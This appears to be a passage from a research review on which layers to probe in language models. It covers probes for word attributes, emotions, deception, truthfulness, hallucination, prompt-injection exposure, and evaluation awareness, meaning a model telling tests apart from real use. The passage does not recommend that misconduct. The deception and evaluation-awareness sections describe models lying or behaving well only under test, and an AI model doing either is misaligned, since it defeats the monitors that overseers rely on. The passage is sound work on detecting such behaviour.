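A fairer test of the link between abstraction and depth must describe each attribute independently of the probes. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) used 58 measures that psychologists and linguists have collected for English words, including how often a word occurs, how pleasant it feels (valence), how tangible the thing it names is (concreteness), and how quickly people recognise it. Five of its ten models are of BERT's type, with 24 layers each. The other five predict the next token and have 14 to 32 billion parameters and 24 to 64 layers.

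For each layer, they trained a linear regression to predict a measure from the word's vector, and then did the same with the values shuffled among the words. The score is the difference in R² (the share of the variation that the regression predicts on new words) between the real and shuffled versions. To summarise where a measure is easiest to read, they calculated a centre of mass:

centre = sum of (l / L) × g(l), divided by the sum of g(l)

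Here g(l) is how far layer l scores above the model's worst layer on that measure. Each layer is weighted in proportion to g(l), so a single layer that scores high by chance has little influence.

Measures of word use, such as frequency, were centred in earlier layers than emotional, social and experiential measures. This order was largely consistent across models. The rank correlation was above 0.30 for every pair of models and reached more than 0.70 between models of the same type.

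"Abstract" in this order would have to mean "about a word's meaning", whether the word is "hammer" or "justice", rather than the everyday opposite of "concrete". Concreteness is in the later group, together with valence. A rating of how tangible an object is concerns the word's meaning, while frequency is about how often its string of letters appears in texts.

The last layer was not the best one for any of the 580 combinations of model and measure. The best layer was in the last fifth of the network in fewer than 1% of cases for models that predict the next token, and in about 7% for models like BERT. This difference makes sense if the final layers of a next-token model have to replace information about the current word with information about the next one, while BERT's final layers still describe the word in the same position.

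Outside those last layers, depth mattered less than the word "order" suggests. When the words appeared in sentences, scores stayed at 80 to 90% of their peak across large parts of the network. Scores varied more with depth in some models, notably Qwen3-32B, where they peaked sharply in the middle. In most models, calling an attribute early or late means only that its scores were modestly higher in earlier or later layers.

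### Emotion and introspection in Claude models

Safety researchers usually want to read something more complex than a word rating, and they often do so at a single layer. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote short stories in which a character felt it. The researchers averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions, which gave one vector per emotion. For most analyses they used a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They don't say how many layers the model has.

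Their reason is that layers around this depth represent the emotion relevant to the text the model is about to produce. The best evidence comes from prompts that differ in a single word or number. In one pair, a user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol. At the digit that differs, the early layers show no systematic difference in emotion. In later layers, the "terrified" vector is much more active for the dangerous dose. Early layers also respond to an emotion word the same way whether the user is "feeling" or "not feeling" it, but by the late layers the response to the negated version has almost disappeared.

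These comparisons show that the early layers would be a poor choice, but they don't show that two thirds of the way through the model is the best depth. Sofroniew and colleagues also compared 14 evenly spaced layers from the central part of the model. The emotion vectors had similar relationships to each other from the early-middle layers to the late ones, so a probe might work well over much of that range.

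Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also found that a layer about two thirds of the way through the model worked best, this time from a sweep over layers. The researchers added a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to the activations of Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer, the model detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. The same layer was best when the model had to report an injected concept while copying out an unrelated sentence.

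The best layer was different in a third test, in which the researchers put an unrelated word into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say it. Adding a vector for the matching concept to earlier activations made the model more likely to accept the word as its own. This worked best slightly past the halfway point, and the layer at two thirds was ineffective. All three results measure the effect of adding a vector, which depends on what later layers do with it as well as on where the model represents the concept. They are therefore indirect evidence about where to probe, and the best depth differed between tests even within one model.

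### Personas and deception

Deception probes on open models mostly use earlier layers. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. They had the model play deceptive and honest characters, and used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction for detecting lies. They used the middle layer, 40, because earlier work on personas had, but they also tested 16 depths from layer 20 upwards. Liars' Bench, the dataset of lies they tested the direction on, comes with a probe that uses layer 20.

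One of the Liars' Bench datasets seems to show that probing at the middle layer works far better than probing at layer 20. In this dataset, the model falsely denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question. The benchmark's probe at layer 20 has an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually ranks honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranks them well.

But 125 of the 139 lies in this dataset are denials of knowledge, and checking whether a reply contains such a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore looked only at replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. On these, the persona directions at the middle layer did no better than random directions. They had been detecting the wording of the denial, so a good score at a middle layer doesn't guarantee that a probe has found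 an abstract attribute.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) instead used data to select the layers for ten lie probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The selected layers ranged from 19 to 37 of 80 (18 to 36 counting from 0), or relative depths of 0.24 to 0.46, so all ten probes are in the first half of the model.

For two of the ten, ordinary validation had picked layers 4 and 5. The researchers considered these unusually early and chose later layers with the help of role-play examples, but this did not clearly improve the probes. Moving one probe from layer 4 to layer 22 raised its AUROC on one test from 0.645 to 0.862 and lowered it on another from 0.520 to 0.170. The later layer gave a stronger signal, but on some tests that signal was reversed.

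*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) swept the layers of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B and chose layer 12 of 32. AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so almost any depth from one third to three fifths would have worked. The paper notes that the safety organisation Apollo Research used layer 22 of 80 for its deception probe on Llama-3.3-70B.

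In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested probes for deceptive arguments across the layers of Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The probes were close to chance in early layers, did best in the middle and declined slightly towards the end. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) relied on this result instead of running its own layer sweep. It tested two depths, 20% and 66%, and justified the second by citing a sharp decline in the final third of the network, though Boxo and colleagues' summary mentions only a slight one. The 66% figure is therefore an inference from smaller models and is weak evidence of where the best layer lies in larger ones.

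The table separates depths that come from a sweep from those that researchers assumed. Layer numbers are as published.

| Study | Model | Layer or depth | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 2/3 | Chosen, with some comparisons across layers |
| *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* | Claude Opus 4.1 | about 2/3; just over 1/2 for one test | Swept, by adding vectors |
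| Al Zami and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | 40 of 80 | Assumed from persona research, then checked at 16 depths |
| *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* | Llama-3.3-70B | 18 to 36 of 80 | Selected on validation or role-play data |
| *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 32 | Swept |
| Boxo and colleagues | Llama and Qwen, 1.5B to 14B | middle | Swept |
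| *Beyond Liars' Bench* | Several | 20% and 66% | Assumed from earlier work |

Probes on Claude models are thus commonly placed two thirds of the way through the network, while those in the deception sweeps tend to work best in the middle or somewhat earlier. The attribute, the model and the method all differ between the two groups, so the table can't show which of these explains the difference in depth. One possible factor is the training data. Many deception probes are trained on pairs in which an instruction tells the model to be honest or to lie, and a probe might detect the effect of that instruction well before the layers that determine what the model writes.

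### When the first layers are best

The clearest exception to the three-stage account comes from probes for social bias. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) trained probes to detect the gender, race, religion or age group that a sentence refers to. When every sentence contained an explicit cue, as in "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", the probes had an AUROC of about 1 at every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, so the choice of layer made almost no difference.

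Hai and Li then used a harder mixture, in which every sentence had a label but only 30% contained a cue to it. Layer 1 or 2 was best in five of the eight combinations of two models and four attributes. Hai and Li explain that the cue lies in single words, and that information about single words is strongest in early layers. The last layer was never the best, and using the best layer instead raised AUROC by 0.009 to 0.060.

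Those differences are small partly because the mixture limits how well any probe can do. Take one random sentence from each class. The chance that both contain a cue is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the chance that exactly one does is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A perfect probe ranks the pair correctly in both cases. In the remaining 49% of pairs it can only guess, so its AUROC is

0.09 + 0.42 + 0.49 / 2 = 0.755

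In Hai and Li's main experiment, which used 300 sentences, the trained probes scored between 0.67 and 0.73, and scores typically varied by about 0.01 between repeats. Some gaps between layers are no larger than that, so the exact best layer is uncertain in at least some combinations. Both models also have only 12 layers. Still, the three-stage account predicts an early best layer for an attribute like this, and a rule of probing two thirds of the way through the model for every attribute would miss it.

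### What "abstract" has to mean

In these studies, "abstract" can mean that a question is hard for a model to answer, that an attribute concerns a word's meaning instead of its use, or that an attribute depends on context. Difficulty predicted depth poorly in Jin and colleagues' experiments. The distinction between meaning and use predicted it better in Tikhomirova and Wulff's, but their ratings apply to single words and can't be used to rank deception against sarcasm. Of the three senses, dependence on context fits the three-stage account best.

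To test the claim, we need to measure how much an attribute depends on context without looking at the layers. A simple way is to train a classifier using only which words occur in the text, and compare its AUROC with that of the best probe. If the word-only classifier does as well, the attribute isn't abstract in that dataset. If it is near chance and the probe does well, the model must have combined words to represent the attribute. If the claim is right, then across many datasets, probe scores should rise at later layers when the word-only classifier does worse. A dataset where the word-only classifier is near chance but a probe at layer 2 does very well would count against the claim.

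On this definition, how abstract an attribute is depends on the dataset. Gender is a word-level attribute when the text says "he" or "she", and a more abstract one when a reader has to infer it from a story. Researchers can easily underestimate how much the words reveal. Al Zami and colleagues built one of their directions from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, and a text classifier told the two sets apart 95% of the time. For a second set of carefully matched questions, the figure was still 86%.

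Even in this form, the account predicts only where a probe's scores should start to rise and that they should fall near the end. Between those points, the attribute tends to persist in the residual stream, which would produce a plateau like the one from layer 11 to layer 20 in Llama-3.1-8B. The three stages don't predict how wide the plateau should be, or whether it should peak at one half, two thirds or four fifths of the depth.

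## How well does one fixed fraction hold across model sizes?

A fair test of a fixed fraction should use models from one family and keep everything else the same, including the labelled texts and the type of probe. Wu and Wei's sweep of Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters comes close to this. The results support a rough rule of probing at about 70% of the depth, though choosing a layer a fixed number from the end works about as well.

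### A sweep of seven Qwen2.5 models

Wu and Wei built their truth dataset from Wikidata5M, a public collection of facts. They picked 37 relations, such as a person's birthplace or political party, and wrote one sentence template for each. Each pair has a true statement and a false one whose answer is true of some other subject, so a probe can't do well just by learning which answers appear in true statements.

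The test statements also use relations missing from the training data. Spelling still gives hints in two of these relations. For example, a person's given name usually appears in their full name, and a classifier that uses only the sentence reaches an AUROC of 0.85 on that relation.

Their sweep covers every layer of the base models, which were not trained to follow instructions. It uses last-token probes and 100,000 statements per model. The table's last column gives the difference in probe error between the last layer and the best one.

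| Model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth | Layers left after it | Gain over the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 16 | 0.67 | 8 | 0.084 |
| 1.5B | 28 | 18 | 0.64 | 10 | 0.085 |
| 3B | 36 | 27 | 0.75 | 9 | 0.056 |
| 7B | 28 | 19 | 0.68 | 9 | 0.049 |
| 14B | 48 | 31 | 0.65 | 17 | 0.022 |
| 32B | 64 | 45 | 0.70 | 19 | 0.025 |
| 72B | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | 16 | 0.018 |

Wu and Wei summarise the best layers as falling at 64 to 80% of depth. That range is wide for picking one layer, since in the 72B model it runs from layer 51 to layer 64. A single fraction of 0.7 falls within three layers of the best one in the six smaller models, but eight layers too early in the 72B model. However, 0.7 was chosen after seeing the results, so this only shows that one fraction can describe most of the family.

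The 1.5B and 7B models are equally deep, but the 7B model is wider and has about five times as many parameters. The best layer is 18 in the smaller model and 19 in the larger one, so in this pair the extra width barely changed it. This supports describing a probe's position in terms of layers and ignoring the parameter count.

The gain over the last layer shrinks by a factor of 4.7, from 0.084 in the smallest model (0.5B) to 0.018 in the largest (72B). The probe error also shrinks, by a factor of about 3.8 according to the power law that Wu and Wei fit to the error at this number of labels. As a share of the remaining error, the gain is only slightly smaller in the largest model, so the choice of layer still seems to matter there.

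The range of 64 to 80% applies only to truth in Qwen2.5, the one attribute and model family for which Wu and Wei swept every layer. They also built datasets for sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection, and probed four other model families, but for those they compared only a few fixed depths.

### Testing the three rules

We can use these numbers to test the three rules for carrying a layer over to another model. In the table below, each rule uses the best layer of one model to predict the best layer of the next larger one. The number in brackets is how far off the prediction was, and a minus sign means the rule picked too early a layer.

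| From | To | Actual best layer | Same index | Same relative depth | Same distance from the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 18 | 16 (−2) | 19 (+1) | 20 (+2) |
| 1.5B | 3B | 27 | 18 (−9) | 23 (−4) | 26 (−1) |
| 3B | 7B | 19 | 27 (+8) | 21 (+2) | 19 (0) |
| 7B | 14B | 31 | 19 (−12) | 33 (+2) | 39 (+8) |
| 14B | 32B | 45 | 31 (−14) | 41 (−4) | 47 (+2) |
| 32B | 72B | 64 | 45 (−19) | 56 (−8) | 61 (−3) |
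| Mean miss | | | 10.7 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

The same-index rule fails, because the best layer moves from 16 to 64 as the models get deeper.

The other two rules are much closer. Keeping the same distance from the end misses by 2.7 layers on average, while keeping the same fraction misses by 3.5 (3.3 before rounding to whole layers). The distance rule is also nearer in four of the six steps. Six steps are too few to settle which rule is better, and the distance rule's lead depends on the step from 32B to 72B. Without that step, both rules miss by 2.6 layers on average.

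Relative depth gives the most accurate predictions over longer jumps in model size. Across all 21 pairs of a smaller and a larger model in this family, predictions of the larger model's best layer miss by an average of 4.4 layers using relative depth, 5.3 using distance from the end and 20 using the same index. These predictions are far from independent, because they reuse the same seven best layers. Long jumps still matter in practice, because anyone who sweeps a small model to choose where to probe a very large one is making such a jump.

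The order changes because the best layer is followed by 8 to 10 layers in the four models with up to 36 layers, but by 16 to 19 in the three deeper ones. A probe placed in the 14B or 32B model at the same distance from the end as in any of the four shallower models is therefore 7 to 11 layers too late. Matching relative depth instead misses by at most five layers in those cases, but it puts the probe 4 to 13 layers too early in the 72B model, depending on which smaller model the depth comes from.

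A straight line through the seven points gives roughly this formula for the best layer l in a model with L layers:

l = 0.82 × L − 4.6

If relative depth were constant, the line would have a slope of about 0.7 and no constant term. If the distance from the end were constant, the slope would be 1. The actual slope is in between, as it would be if the ends of the network had a fixed number of layers and only the middle grew. With four fixed layers at each end, this third rule misses by an average of 3.0 layers from one size to the next, which is also between the errors of the other two. Seven points are too few to distinguish the three rules.

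Probing too early may also increase the error more than probing too late. In the 72B model, the error rises after the best layer, but at the last layer it is only 0.018 higher than at the best. If it rises steadily, probing anywhere between layers 64 and 80 adds at most 0.018. That limit doesn't apply to layers before the best one, and choosing by relative depth places the probe too early in this model.

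### The case for counting from the end

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, argue that a layer's distance from the end of the model is a more stable guide than its relative depth. They train probes to detect hallucinations, meaning wrong answers to questions. Their main idea is to insert a few trained vectors into the prompt to make the activations easier to probe, but they also compare layers. They use three sizes of Qwen3 and three datasets: GSM8K (maths problems), TriviaQA (short factual questions) and MedQA (multiple-choice questions from medical exams).

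They probe both before the model starts to answer and at the second-to-last token once it has finished. For each model, they report the median of the best layers for the three datasets.

| Model | Layers | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | layer 19 (0.68), 9 left | layer 19 (0.68), 9 left |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | layer 25 (0.69), 11 left | layer 25 (0.69), 11 left |
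| Qwen3-32B | 64 | layer 53 (0.83), 11 left | layer 57 (0.89), 7 left |

The best layer's relative depth rises in the largest model, while its distance from the end stays between 7 and 11 layers. All the evidence for using distance instead of relative depth comes from that model. From the best layer in the 0.6B model, relative depth predicts layer 24 for the 8B model and distance predicts layer 27, and the best layer is 25. From the best layer in the 8B model, relative depth predicts layer 44 for the 32B model and distance predicts layer 53. The best layer is 53 before the answer and 57 after it.

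Mrykhin and Malykh also report medians over the three models for each dataset.

| Dataset | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | depth 0.58, 15 left | depth 0.68, 15 left |
| GSM8K | depth 0.69, 11 left | depth 0.69, 9 left |
| MedQA | depth 0.83, 9 left | depth 0.89, 3 left |

After the answer, the median number of layers left ranges from 3 on MedQA to 15 on TriviaQA. It varies more between datasets than between models, so a distance measured on one dataset could be far off on another, even in the same model.

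The TriviaQA results also show that the distance from the best layer to the end of the model is not stable in every dataset. After the answer, the median depth is 0.68 and the median number of layers left is 15. No single layer in any of the three models fits both numbers, so the two medians must come from different models. Only layer 19 of the 28-layer 0.6B model has a depth that rounds to 0.68, so that model has 9 layers left. For the median to be 15, the 8B and 32B models must each have at least 15 left. The best layer in the 8B model is therefore 21 or earlier, a depth of at most 0.58. For the median depth to be 0.68, the best layer in the 32B model must then be deeper than 0.68, which places it between layers 44 and 49.

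On this dataset, the number of layers after the best one grows from 9 in the smallest model to between 15 and 20 in the largest. Keeping the 0.6B model's relative depth predicts layer 43 of the 32B model, while keeping its distance from the end predicts layer 55. The actual best layer is closer to 43, unless it is layer 49, which is equally far from both.

Qwen3-0.6B on MedQA, one of the nine combinations of model and dataset, provides almost no evidence about which layer to probe. The linear probe has an AUROC of 0.514. With 1,273 test questions, luck alone typically moves a chance-level score by 0.016 or more, so the probe may not be detecting anything. If so, the best layer is just the one with the luckiest score, yet it is one of the three values behind both the median for Qwen3-0.6B and the median for MedQA.

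Another problem is that Mrykhin and Malykh label each model's own answers as right or wrong, so the probes for different models are trained on different mistakes. The 32B model's mistakes are probably on harder questions than the 0.6B model's, and they may be easiest to detect at a different depth. Wu and Wei avoid this by giving every model the same labeled statements.

The best distance from the end also differs between the two studies for models with 64 layers. Wu and Wei's truth probe works best with 19 layers left in Qwen2.5-32B, while the median for hallucination in Qwen3-32B is 11 or 7. Even if distance from the end is a better rule in some cases, the right distance depends on the attribute or the model family. Mrykhin and Malykh themselves use a fixed fraction of 0.6 in the version of their method that they chose before running any experiments.

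### Larger exceptions

In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), the best depths for hallucination probes fit none of the rules. The best depth is 9% in GPT-2 Small and 59% in GPT-2 XL, the largest model in that family. In the Pythia family, it is 45% at 160 million parameters, 47% at 1.4 billion and 25% at 6.9 billion. In Qwen2.5-7B it is 85%, about five layers later than the best layer for Wu and Wei's truth probe in the 7B model.

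Some of these numbers may be errors. For Pythia-410M, the best layer is the embedding, which the paper says could be due to a fault in extracting the activations. The paper also calls the result for the 6.9B model anomalous. Without those two models, the best depth still ranges from 9% to 85%.

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) also found that the best depth differed across eight models. Its probes detect whether an AI agent has read text containing hidden instructions from an attacker. They scored well across a broad range of layers in some models and a narrow range in others. The paper recommends choosing the layer separately for each model.

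Even if the best depth differs a lot between models, a fixed fraction may still give a good probe when performance changes little with depth. In the three models of *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), AUROC for each concept varied by at most 0.04 from three eighths of the depth upwards. The narrow ranges in some of the prompt-injection results show that a fixed fraction far from the best layer doesn't always give a good probe.

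### Nine models from three families

Odonnat and colleagues provide the broadest evidence for a fixed fraction. They probed three sizes each of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, with 1 to 12 billion parameters and 16 to 48 layers. Their 24 classification tasks cover 31 languages and include sentiment, news topics and sarcasm. They trained each probe on only 8 to 16 examples per class, using activations averaged over each text's tokens. They repeated this ten times with different examples and reported accuracy.

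For each model, accuracy averaged over all tasks peaked at a depth of around 70% in Qwen3 and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. The best depth stayed between 50% and 70% across sizes and averaged 60% over the nine models.

The results for Llama 3 and Gemma 3 fit a fixed relative depth better than a fixed distance from the end. Llama 3 1B has 16 layers, so a best depth near 50% leaves about 8 layers after the probe. Leaving 8 layers in the 32-layer 8B model would put the probe at layer 24, or 75% of the depth, which is outside the range of best depths. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 26 layers, so a probe near 50% leaves about 13. Leaving 13 in the 48-layer 12B model would put the probe at layer 35, or 73%.

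The Llama result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Meta made the 1B and 3B models by removing parts of the 8B model and training them further. The smaller models may therefore have inherited the 8B model's arrangement of layers. This objection doesn't apply to Gemma 3, since Google trained each size from scratch. The Qwen3 models have either 28 or 36 layers, too small a difference to tell the two rules apart.

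The 70% for Qwen3 agrees with the medians of 0.68 and 0.69 that Mrykhin and Malykh found in the 0.6B and 8B models, even though the tasks and readouts are very different. Only their 32B model differs, and it is deeper than any model Odonnat and colleagues tested. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the deepest is also the furthest from 0.7, but Qwen2.5-32B, which is as deep as Qwen3-32B, has its best layer almost exactly at 0.7. A fraction measured on models with fewer than about 50 layers is therefore less certain in deeper ones, and in two of these three deep models it would have put the probe too early.

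An average over 24 tasks also hides differences between them. On the residual stream, moving the probe from the last layer to 60% of the depth raised average accuracy on each of the eight sentiment tasks, by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points. Results on news and other topic tasks were mixed. The same move lowered accuracy by 4.7 points for classifying tweets by topic and by 2.2 points for encyclopaedia entries.

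### Where inside the layer to probe

Odonnat and colleagues probed eight places inside each layer, not just the residual stream at its end. In the notation used earlier, h is the vector that enters the layer, a is what attention adds and m is what the feedforward network adds. The places are:

- Norm(h), the input to attention
- a, the output of attention
- h + a, the residual stream after attention
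- Norm(h + a), the input to the feedforward network
- three points in the feedforward network: after its first matrix, after its nonlinear function, and at its output m
- h + a + m, the residual stream after the whole layer

The input to the feedforward network, Norm(h + a), was the best place to probe in eight of the nine models. In Gemma 3 4B, the best place was just after the feedforward network's first matrix. The end of the layer, where most researchers probe, was not the best place in any of the nine.

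Odonnat and colleagues therefore propose probing language models at a fixed point, Norm(h + a) at 60% of the depth. The table compares this choice with the residual stream at the same depth and with the best combination of layer and place. The last three columns give the percentage-point change in accuracy relative to probing the residual stream at the last layer.

| Model | Layers | Accuracy at the last layer (%) | Residual stream at 60% | Norm(h + a) at 60% | Best combination |
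|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28 | 55.5 | +0.6 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 56.6 | +0.1 | +2.9 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 57.6 | +0.7 | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3 1B | 16 | 56.6 | −1.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 28 | 58.9 | +0.8 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 59.9 | +1.3 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 59.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 60.9 | +0.8 | +2.3 | +3.0 |
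| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 61.5 | +1.0 | +2.6 | +2.8 |

The fixed choice recovered 86% of the possible gain on average. This figure is somewhat optimistic, because Odonnat and colleagues chose both the place and the depth after seeing the test results for these models and tasks. The fixed choice did better than the last layer in 78% of the 216 combinations of model and task.

Moving the probe to 60% of the depth while keeping it on the residual stream adds only 0.5 points on average. Switching to Norm(h + a) at that depth adds another 2.0, and the best combination adds a further 0.4. In these experiments, the probe's position within the layer mattered more than the exact depth.

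Normalisation itself must be part of the reason. The vector h + a is the same one before normalisation, and it was never the best place. In these models, normalisation divides each entry of a vector x by the vector's root mean square and multiplies it by a learned weight g for that position:

Norm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ × xᵢ / √(mean of the squared entries of x)

Normalisation matters when a readout averages over tokens. If a text has two tokens with the vectors (100, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (50, 0.5), which almost entirely reflects the first token. Normalising each vector first, with weights of 1, gives (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41), which average to (0.71, 0.71), so both tokens count equally. Normalisation also makes the activations a more convenient size for a probe with a fixed penalty on large weights.

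The results for Llama 3 1B fit this explanation. Its loss of 1.1 points on the residual stream comes mostly from two small tasks. Accuracy fell from 70.8 to 51.6% on news in Siswati, a southern African language, and from 56.5 to 42.0% on Italian legal texts. Without these two tasks, the average would have risen by 0.4 points. In the same layer, Norm(h + a) gave 74.4% on the Siswati task and 53.3% on the Italian one. Only the feedforward output m is added between the two places, so the information was probably still in the residual stream but harder for a probe with few examples to use.

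The advantage may be smaller for a typical safety probe. Wu and Wei read a single token, so one large vector can't dominate an average, and they rescale every activation value before fitting the probe. With 100,000 labels, their probes can also learn to ignore irrelevant variation, which is difficult with 8 to 16 examples per class.

These differences may also explain why the two studies find opposite trends with size. Wu and Wei's gain over the last layer shrinks in larger models, while the gain from Norm(h + a) at 60% depth grows with size in all three families, for example from 2.1 to 3.5 points in Qwen3. Someone with few labels may therefore gain more from testing Norm(h + a) at one or two depths than from sweeping the residual stream. In Odonnat and colleagues' experiments, even the best residual-stream layer for each model recovered only 39% of the possible gain.

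## For which attributes does the best depth move as models grow?

Wu and Wei's truth probe worked best at 64 to 80% of the depth in every size of Qwen2.5. The best depth did move for evaluation awareness, which here means that a model's activations differ between prompts from tests and prompts from real use. Safety researchers worry about it because a model that can tell the difference could behave well only during tests. In Qwen2.5, probes for evaluation awareness worked best near the end of two of the smaller models and at the very start of the 14B and 32B models. This is the largest reported shift in best depth with model size, but much of it seems to come from how researchers built and scored the probes.

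### Evaluation awareness in eleven models

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) developed the method on one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and Manek applied it to eleven smaller ones. The method uses 203 pairs of short prompts. In a typical pair, both prompts ask "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?" and offer the answers (A) Yes and (B) No, but one ends with A and the other with B. One ending implies a test and the other implies real use. The direction at each layer is the difference between the mean activation at the answer letter for the test prompts and the mean for the real-use prompts.

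Manek tests the direction on 400 questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a public benchmark of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Half the questions come from tests and half from real use. Manek computes the direction from one token per prompt, but scores each question by averaging the scores of nearly all its tokens.

| Model | Layers | Best relative depth | AUROC there |
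|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24 | 0.33 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 0.96 | 0.791 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 0.97 | 0.792 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 0.56 | 0.690 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 0.021 | 0.754 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 0.031 | 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 0.885 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 0.976 | 0.660 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 0.304 | 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 0.375 | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 0.43 | 0.694 |

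Manek describes a systematic shift from late layers in small models to early layers in large ones, in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, but the evidence for a steady trend is thin. The smallest Qwen model peaks a third of the way up, and the rank correlation between size and best depth across the six Qwen models is −0.54. About 15% of random orderings would give a correlation at least that negative. In Gemma 2, the shift depends entirely on the 27B model, where even the best layer separates the two kinds of question poorly. Manek makes no claim about a trend in Llama 3.2, because its two sizes are close together and both peak near the middle.

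### Other studies with the same method

Nguyen and colleagues built directions from six datasets and scored each at all 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. The four best directions peaked at layer 23 or 24, a depth of about 0.3, with AUROCs from 0.794 to 0.829. The weakest peaked at layer 71 with 0.642. The direction built from the simple question pairs that Manek later used scored 0.816 at layer 23. Classifiers that used only the prompt's length or its number of special characters scored 0.584 and 0.598, so neither cue alone explains the result.

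Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, extended the method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The best layers were mostly early to middle ones. Gemma 3 27B was an exception, doing best at layer 3. They left Qwen2.5 out of the main analysis because its results looked anomalous. Its probe performance tended to spike in late layers, although the 32B model did best at layer 2.

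*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of models. It reports a median best depth of 0.46 across 35 models and states that very few models peak beyond the midpoint. But in its detailed results, which have 36 rows, at least 15 of the best layers are past the midpoint. Nine are in the first fifth of the network and eight are in the last fifth, so the median is little help in deciding where to probe any one model.

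All four studies build the direction and average the token scores in much the same way, but they pick the best layer differently.

| Study | Models | Test questions | Best layer is the one with | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Situational Awareness Dataset | Highest AUROC | About 0.3 for the four best directions |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 15, plus Qwen2.5 | 400 from the same dataset | AUROC furthest from 0.5 | Mostly early to middle |
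| Manek | 11 | The same 400 | Highest AUROC | 0.02 to 0.98 |
| Nayan and colleagues | 35 | A subset | Highest AUROC | Median 0.46 |

Choosing the layer with the highest AUROC and choosing the one with the AUROC furthest from 0.5 can give different answers, because a direction can point the wrong way. If the AUROC is 0.70 at layer 5 and 0.20 at layer 30, layer 30 separates the two classes better, but with the scores reversed. Chaudhary and colleagues would pick layer 30, while the other studies' rule would give layer 5.

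Such reversals happen. In the instruction-trained Gemma 3 4B, Nayan and colleagues found that the highest AUROC was 0.755 but the average over all layers was 0.465, so some layers must be below 0.5. Manek warns that the sign of the scores has no fixed meaning, but still reports the layer with the highest AUROC.

Studies that share a model often agree on its best layer. Manek found that layer 2 was best in Qwen2.5 32B, as did Chaudhary and colleagues. For Llama 3.2 1B and 3B and Gemma 2 2B, Manek's best layers are within one layer of those that Nayan and colleagues found in the instruction-trained versions. The studies use largely the same prompts and test questions, so their agreement mostly shows that the calculation is repeatable.

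For Gemma 2 9B, Manek found that the best layer was 41 of 42, while Nayan and colleagues found that it was layer 5 in both the base and the instruction-trained versions. If layer 5 is correct, the 9B model would peak earlier than the 27B one, so the best layer in Gemma 2 would no longer move steadily from late to early as the models grow.

### One model can have several best layers

If the best depth depended only on a model's size, changing the prompts would not move it. Nayan and colleagues' results allow two checks of this, and the best depth moved in both.

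They ran each Qwen3 model twice, with its "thinking" mode on and off. This setting changes only the format of the prompt, not the model's weights. In the 14B model, which has 40 layers, the best layer is 7 with thinking on and 34 with it off. The AUROCs are 0.696 and 0.684, a difference well within the sampling error for a few hundred questions. In the 8B model, which has 36 layers, the best layer is 5 with thinking on and 21 with it off. These shifts within a single model are as large as many of the differences between models that Manek attributes to size.

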